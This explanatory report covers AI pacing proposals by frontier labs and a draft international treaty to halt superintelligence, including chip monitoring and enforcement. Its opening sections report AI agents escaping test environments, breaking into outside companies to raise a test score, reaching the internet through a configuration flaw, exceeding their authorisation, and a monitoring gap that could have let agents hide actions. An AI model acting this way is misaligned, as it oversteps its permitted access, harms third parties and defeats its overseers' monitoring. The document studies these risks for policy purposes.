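In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

The company later described the pause more narrowly, saying it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for its latest models, for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to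 Astra*. Other work continued, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to customers six days after that run restarted. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published findings on the break-in in late August, but their investigation covered what the agents had done, not whether the training had stopped.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that were set up incorrectly. On 31 August it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Other training evidently continued, since METR later found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. The company had not yet given outside evaluators permanent access, so the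 public had to rely on its own account of what had stopped.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Under that wording, it could still train smaller models and sell models it had already released. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed on 1 October.

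OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who relied on the company's announcements would have thought for three weeks that the pause was still going on. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In each of these cases, the company that had paused also decided when it was safe to resume.

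At the end of September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. On 17 November OpenAI released a newer model, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have skipped GPT-6.1.

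Shelving one model therefore did not stop the line it belonged to, and customers got a stronger model after waiting some weeks longer. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the new model "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published his case for pacing on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. He wanted every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

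He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
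2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Amodei attached conditions about China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. These conditions make the third step harder, because it requires the Chinese government to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold China back.

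Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

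These endorsements committed the people who made them to very little. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). But a company that trains more capable models without releasing them is not slowing down, and it may be using them to build the next ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

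### What companies had carried out by December

The first step has gone furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House accord of September recommended something similar to other companies. METR used this kind of access to find that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice the earlier rate, which no outsider could have established without it. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies' commitments but complains that neither has given the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect.

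Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and to make the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, harder to steal. No incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

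According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one of them while testing continued, but smaller research projects went on. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic's waiting period is the measure that bears most directly on superintelligence. When the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model help build more powerful successors, except in safety work. Amodei would like the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. If new models keep coming about that often, a 14-day wait would take up a fifth of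 the interval, and a 60- to 90-day wait most or all of it. Anthropic can currently drop its rule at any time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment.

The second step, agreement among the companies, hasn't happened. In October Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to accept one. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal.

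In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

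One proposal is to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten on average, its perplexity is 10. A perfect predictor would score 1. The average is geometric, which means multiplying the probabilities together and taking a root. One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can compute it during pretraining, before the model has learned to do anything dangerous with tools.

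Perplexity is not easy to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One difficulty is that companies split text into pieces differently. Suppose a model gives a 100-word passage a probability of one in 10^100. Its perplexity per word is 10. If another company splits the passage into 200 pieces and its model gives the whole passage the same probability, the perplexity per piece is √10, or about 3.2, though both models predict equally well. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a company's systems could grow more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code that outsiders can't check.

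Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits. On the third step, the American and Chinese governments have talked about AI but have not agreed to slow anything down.

### Giving up the lead

The usual objection to pausing alone is that rivals carry on. They did, in every case where the dates are known:

| Who held back | What | When | What rivals released or announced meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
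| OpenAI | Its largest run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6, a test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (restricted access) |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October to 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out | Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 |
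| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

The table shows that no rival waited for the pauses to end before releasing models, but it doesn't show that anyone sped up to take advantage, because rivals had probably trained most of these models before the pauses began. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, one of Google's managers had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.

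OpenAI lost some ground in the weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests. GPT-6.2 Astra returned the company to second place, scoring 62 in mid-November against 65 for Fable 5.2 and 60 for Carbon. So a company can stop for 11 days, withhold a model for a few weeks, and remain near the front. Investors did not seem to mind restraint either. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only 11 days, closed up 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though they may have risen for other reasons.

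A company can voluntarily pause for only about as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind, and Anthropic has said in its policy since February that it is not. Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

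Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing what standards other laboratories were following. They argue that under common standards, careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. This is an assurance game, which no company can solve by itself.

Amodei raises the same objection to any halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger thezvi replies that this is an argument against America stopping while China continues, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everybody. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, suggest he would not.

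### Chips that pile up

Another objection is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Altman used this argument in early 2023 as a reason to build sooner. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they can train a far larger model as soon as the pause ends than any they trained before it. People would miss the intermediate models, which might have given them some warning.

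Genewein and colleagues estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year, which suggests how large the jump after a pause could be. After a six-week pause, the next run could be about 17% larger than it would have been at the start, which hardly matters. After six months it could be twice as large, and after a year four times. If methods also kept improving threefold a year, a one-year pause would have an effect like that of a twelvefold increase in compute. After ten years of fourfold yearly growth, the chips alone would allow a run a million times larger.

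That last figure is unrealistic, because most of the growth comes from higher spending, and companies would not keep spending more on chips for models they weren't allowed to train. If spending stayed level and the price of computing kept falling by a factor of 1.5 a year, a training run could be about 58 times larger after ten years. Research on methods would probably slow too, since some of it depends on large experiments. But companies would still want chips to run their existing models, and could later use many of those chips for training.

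Even in the worst case, companies end the pause with no more chips than they would have had without it. A pause that does nothing about chips can therefore still delay superintelligence until it ends. But researchers would lose the chance to learn from gradually stronger systems, as biologists did from their first cautious experiments with recombinant DNA. Possible remedies are to limit chips as well as training, or to lift the pause in stages. For example, each new training run could be limited to twice the compute of the last, with six months required between runs, so that a fourfold increase would take a year. Someone would have to enforce those stages at a time when every company had the hardware to skip them.

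### Slower progress towards the same danger

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objects that pacing does not remove the danger, because the companies still intend to build superintelligence and would only build it later. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a similar complaint the day Amodei published his second essay. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

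Amodei replies that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on today's models, which are much more informative than those of 2023, could greatly reduce it. In the example of two rivals, he expects pacing to lower p, the probability of a catastrophe.

Whether slowing down would work depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows. Suppose superintelligence is two years away at the present speed and making it safe would take three. Halving the speed gives researchers four years, which is enough. If making it safe would take ten years, halving the speed only postpones the catastrophe from the second year to the fourth. Amodei's plan allows for this in principle, since he would block models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. If the improvement never came, pacing would become a halt.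 But he has proposed no actual thresholds, and a regulator who had to keep blocking models for eight years would face all the pressures that a treaty would.

The slowdown so far is also smaller than the acceleration it is meant to offset. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, the company would have to cut its speed almost in half to return to the pace of 2025. Even if all its progress stopped for six weeks, which is far more than it has done, it would catch up with the old trend about 13 weeks after the stop began and then move ahead of it.

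Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi points out that he does not explain how the company would find that out, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause had a more precise trigger, but the company dropped that promise because its competitors had not made the same one.

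## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty could bind Anthropic and all its competitors to the same limits. Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wrote it for a situation that does not exist yet, in which the American and Chinese governments both fear superintelligence enough to do without it, possibly for decades.

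### What the members would promise

Under the first article, a member must not develop or deploy superintelligence and must stop anyone on its territory from doing so. It must also help other members prevent such development elsewhere, or at least not obstruct them. Since nobody knows which step would be the last safe one, members also must not do anything that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence.

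The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a machine for that, so Scher and colleagues add a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to look for oversized training runs and undeclared chips.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. It would oversee a technical body that keeps the registers, coordinates inspections and adjusts the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The council could admit more countries. Countries outside it could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

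### The limits

The draft sets these limits on training compute and on chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without a report |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
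| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only at a monitored site |

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The technical body can authorise exceptions, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine, and companies can keep running their existing models.

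DeepSeek could not have trained R1 under these rules, because training it took about four times the maximum computation. People could still use R1, and a company could adapt it with the inspectors' approval, using up to a fortieth of the computation used to train it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so a treaty could not take them back.

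The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist could train small models freely and would be unlikely to exceed the training maximum by accident.

The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the treaty's maximum of 10^24, and none caused a catastrophe. Some critics therefore think the limits are too strict. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows where the danger starts, and because better methods will get more capability out of the same number of operations. Others worry that superintelligence might need as few as 10^20 operations. A single H100 can perform that many in 28 hours, so if they are right, no limit on chips would help.

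### One chip from factory to scrap

Inspectors could record new AI chips before anyone had a chance to hide them, because so few companies and plants are involved in making them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips need. Those plants print the circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms make most of the fast memory that goes with the processors.

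The treaty would be awkward to apply in Taiwan because it would be run partly by China, which claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Monitoring starts in the factory and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. If a cloud company in Texas buys a chip, the technical body approves the sale by default because the United States is a member. It would normally refuse a buyer in a non-member country. The US government gives 14 days' notice before the chip moves, and inspectors may watch the transfer. The government also records the chip's location, type and serial number in a register, which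 it updates at least every 90 days.

The chip spends its working life at a declared site. Large data centres can stay where they are once they have cameras and other security equipment. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do, but they keep ownership. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, and if they cannot tell, the operator has to switch the chips off. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, since otherwise an owner could hide working chips by reporting them broken.

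Now suppose China has evidence that 5,000 chips are missing from the site in Texas. It reports its concern, and the United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the report and five days to explain. If China is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a challenge inspection of the place where it thinks the chips went. Once the council approves the request, the United States must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can search vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the United States give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

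The draft treaty's council approves inspections only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to do much of the checking themselves. An American veto would look suspicious, but China still would not know where the chips were. The consensus rule is probably the draft's weakest clause. It would be easy to strengthen, but a superpower might then not sign.

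### Chips that nobody has registered

Monitoring factories does nothing about the chips they have already sold. New chips will soon outnumber those, but the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly hidden clusters could reach the limits, and when governments should have found them:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding the cluster |
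|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

This timetable comes from an appendix. The treaty itself gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, which seems optimistic if the smallest ones take two years to find.

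Large sites are hard to hide. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, and the power lines they need are visible even on public satellite images. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. But 1,000 chips draw less than a megawatt, about as much as a small factory. Governments would have to find those sites by going through sales records, questioning technicians and setting up undercover purchases. Missing one such site would not be a disaster if training methods stayed the same, because 1,000 H100s would need about 16 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. More efficient methods would shorten that time, so the draft also bans research into them.

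Smuggling is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. The Chinese government may not know where all these chips are, and even if it did, the American government might not believe its count.

China can also now legally buy Nvidia's H200, which is about six times as powerful as the best chip American rules previously allowed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). These sales add to the stock that inspectors would have to track, but they leave records, so they are less of a problem for a treaty than smuggled chips.

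New factories would do more lasting damage to the system, because a factory can keep making AI chips long after companies have replaced the first ones. China already produces some of its own, such as Huawei's Ascend series, though according to the Institute for Security and Technology, Nvidia's H200 still has better software and works better in large clusters. If Chinese factories catch up, watching TSMC and ASML will no longer be enough, and the United States will need inspectors inside factories in China. American export controls may speed this up, because they give Chinese firms a reason to make what they cannot buy. Under the draft, members could trade chips fairly freely, but both governments would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, and they could cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

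### Checks available now and hardware still to come

Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out whether it is training a new model, preferably without seeing the company's secrets.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is one check that needs no new technology, and MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers singles it out as easy to introduce. The draft treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops employees from reporting violations, and members would offer asylum to informants and their families. A secret project with tens of thousands of chips needs builders, technicians and researchers, some of whom may report it because they fear superintelligence too.

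Other checks work on existing chips but still need testing. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, whose work MIRI summarises, developed a classifier that uses a chip's behaviour to distinguish training from physics simulations or running a finished model, without reading the data on the chip. A developer who knew about the classifier would try to disguise training, so the classifier has to detect disguised training too.

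Inspectors could also slow down the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so slow connections hamper training but still allow ordinary use. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines the main weakness, which is that newer training methods need much less communication.

A third approach is to repeat some of the work that a data centre declares. If the operator says its chips are running a certain model for customers, inspectors can give their own copy the same inputs and compare the outputs. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at tasks are used to train it further. An operator could produce those attempts at a monitored site while pretending to serve customers, but would have to get them out of the site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI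 training* sets a target of less than 0.01% for the share of outgoing data that could carry anything hidden, which is less than 100 megabytes a day at a site that sends out a terabyte a day.

The author guesses that any one of several such measures would probably make training with current methods infeasible. Governments might need about a year to put them in place, and developers would need at least another year to find a way around them, if there is one. That delay might give governments time to develop better security features for the chips. But the estimate assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up research, and METR's findings at Anthropic weaken that assumption.

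The strongest checks would be built into the chips. For example, a chip might stop working unless several governments kept renewing its licence. It might also prove roughly where it is by replying to a coded message. No signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the sender. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to send the reply from a different machine.

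Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chip features that could resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years, and they know of no significant progress since. Owners would then have to modify or replace their existing chips. Until they did, the treaty would depend on inspectors and cameras inside the data centres.

### Enforcement, up to force

The penalties start with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or there is no time for them, a member may sabotage an AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. This applies to members, former members and countries that never joined, on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It must try to spare civilians, and it may not use the attack to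 take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate if it follows these rules.

A single member can decide that the evidence justifies an attack, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. An inspection needs the consent of both superpowers, so the draft makes it procedurally easier for either of them to bomb a suspicious building than to inspect it.

Attacking a suspected site without inspecting it first is dangerous, because even good intelligence often identifies the wrong building. Suppose one of 1,000 suspicious industrial sites hides a banned training run, and analysts identify such runs 99% of the time but also wrongly flag about 1% of innocent sites. They will flag about 11 sites, ten of them innocent. A government that attacked one of the 11 would have about a 9% chance of hitting the right one.

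The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges around 2010 and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was far less risky than an attack by the United States or China on the other would be. A government may also break its promise not to retaliate once its own territory is bombed, and a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

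MIRI answers that frightened governments might attack an AI project anyway, and that the treaty gives them alternatives, such as inspections and a procedure for settling disputes. This is a reasonable argument about governments that share the fear, but a government that sees superintelligence as just a useful technology would regard an attack on its data centre as an act of war.

Between the United States and China, the more believable threat is probably to start building again if the other cheats. Either could do so quickly, because both would still have their chips. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring this because countries would lose the benefits of existing AI and be less likely to sign.

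The draft tries to stop members from leaving with their chips. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. But a government that leaves to build more powerful AI is unlikely to give up its chips first. The notes suggest that each superpower could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. That would be a stronger safeguard, provided both agreed to it and nobody else found out how to use the switches.

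### Why a state would join

Scher and colleagues expect governments to join out of fear, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough once leaders understand it. In the example of two rivals, 10% is just above the risk at which each side starts to prefer halting, if it is sure that the other will halt too. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the treaty to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The two superpowers could then attract other countries by offering security and access to AI chips, which members could not sell to countries outside the treaty.

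Critics doubt it would get that far. If China proposed the treaty, American politicians could accuse it of trying to slow the United States down. Leaders who feared superintelligence would still have to persuade legislators and companies that did not. There is also an unpromising precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union refused.

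The current draft partly meets the objection that no superpower would hand so much power to an international body. An earlier version relied on a much more centralised authority, but this one leaves most of the checking to American and Chinese agencies and gives both governments a veto. That makes it less attractive to other countries, because France or India, for example, would have to accept limits that the United States and China could change without them. But the two most powerful members would be under the same limits as the rest, unlike the nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

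The treaty could also lose support over surveillance, especially in democracies, because governments would track researchers and oversee private data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. That argument may persuade voters who expect superintelligence soon, but others will mainly be concerned about the surveillance.

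The most serious difficulty is that the treaty depends on governments already being afraid, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not exist. It says this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. In the meantime, it suggests smaller steps. The United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. Later they could tell each other about large training runs in advance and test ways of checking limits before agreeing to any. A finished draft would save time in a crisis, and the smaller steps would be useful even if no treaty followed.

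### How the halt would end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. The treaty's articles don't include these suggestions. Both superpowers would have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt.

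*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews treaties from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them specifies a goal that, once met, would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The lack of such a goal matters less for a treaty against germ warfare, whose members presumably never want the weapons back, than for a treaty whose members may hope to build superintelligence once it is safe.

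It is hard to write a condition for ending the halt that is both clear and accurate. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, but its passing is no evidence that the danger has gone. Requiring experts to consider superintelligence safe would address the danger more directly, but Finke expects companies to work hard to meet that condition whether or not the danger has gone. Someone who wanted the halt to continue might work just as hard to prevent the condition from being met.

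Members could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025. A sharp fall in that number would be reassuring about the models in use, but not about the stronger ones that the treaty forbids. An opponent of lifting the halt could also cause an incident on purpose.

They could also require a capable model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got it to fail on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for lifting the halt, the halt would have ended too early.

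A council of experts could judge the danger as a whole. Finke considers asking it whether human extinction in the next 25 years would be substantially less likely with the treaty than without it. But one government might worry more about unemployment than extinction, and another might want to be more cautious than the experts, so neither would readily let the experts decide. Finke therefore recommends setting up an organisation to propose conditions during the first five years and letting the members accept or reject them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval.

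If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so if a country outside the treaty started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. This protects their lead, but it also means one country outside the treaty could restart the race.

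An agreement with no exit clause could lose support before it achieved anything. Under general treaty law, a state can normally leave such a treaty only if all the other members consent. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and argues that a government with too little freedom to leave is more likely to cheat. Some governments would refuse to sign. The longer the halt lasted, the more medical and economic benefits people would believe they were missing, and a government would find those losses harder to defend if it could see no end to the halt.

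If the treaty has an expiry date, companies that expect it to lapse will prepare for that day. An expiry date also gives an advantage to whoever wants to resume development. Suppose making superintelligence safe takes 15 years, and the members never agree on conditions but can keep extending the treaty by two years at a time. They would need five extensions, and if each had a 90% chance of success, the halt would have only about a 59% chance of lasting long enough.

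Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the halt continues unless both superpowers agree to relax it, which makes it less likely to end early. But a superpower that badly wanted to resume would not feel bound for long. Some people who favour slow, supervised development say that such regimes often broke down in their war games. They would rather use whatever time a treaty provides for safety research on more capable models than rely on a halt of several decades. The draft already calls for a review conference every three years. If each conference also had to publish the remaining obstacles to lifting the halt, members could see whether they were making progress, and the halt would not end merely because they had failed to agree.

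## Stopping AI research itself

A halt meant to last for decades needs more than limits on chips and training runs, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If a dangerous capability would take 1,000 times the permitted training compute today, how long the limit keeps it out of reach depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

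Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold improvement a year. They looked only at pretraining. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year, though a rough check in the same paper gave anything from 2 to 400 times. The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the model that needed the least compute to reach each of a series of benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. The median improvement was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60.

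| Improvement per year | Source | How long the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. The draft treaty lets owners keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. If that allowance had to fall to a third of its size each year, it would be down to a single chip within about two and a half years.

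The two highest rates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability someone else has already reached. Those developers know the capability is possible, and they can train their own models on the stronger model's outputs. During a successful halt, nobody would have built the dangerous model, so there would be nothing to copy. The lower rates are therefore probably a better guide. Even at the lowest rate, a thousandfold margin would disappear in less than eight years.

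### Progress without large experiments

Methods might improve more slowly if nobody could run large experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Even counting other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

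Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. So if the largest training runs stopped growing, some of the apparent progress in methods might stop too. A hundredfold gain over 11 years works out to only about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the thousandfold margin would last more than 16 years.

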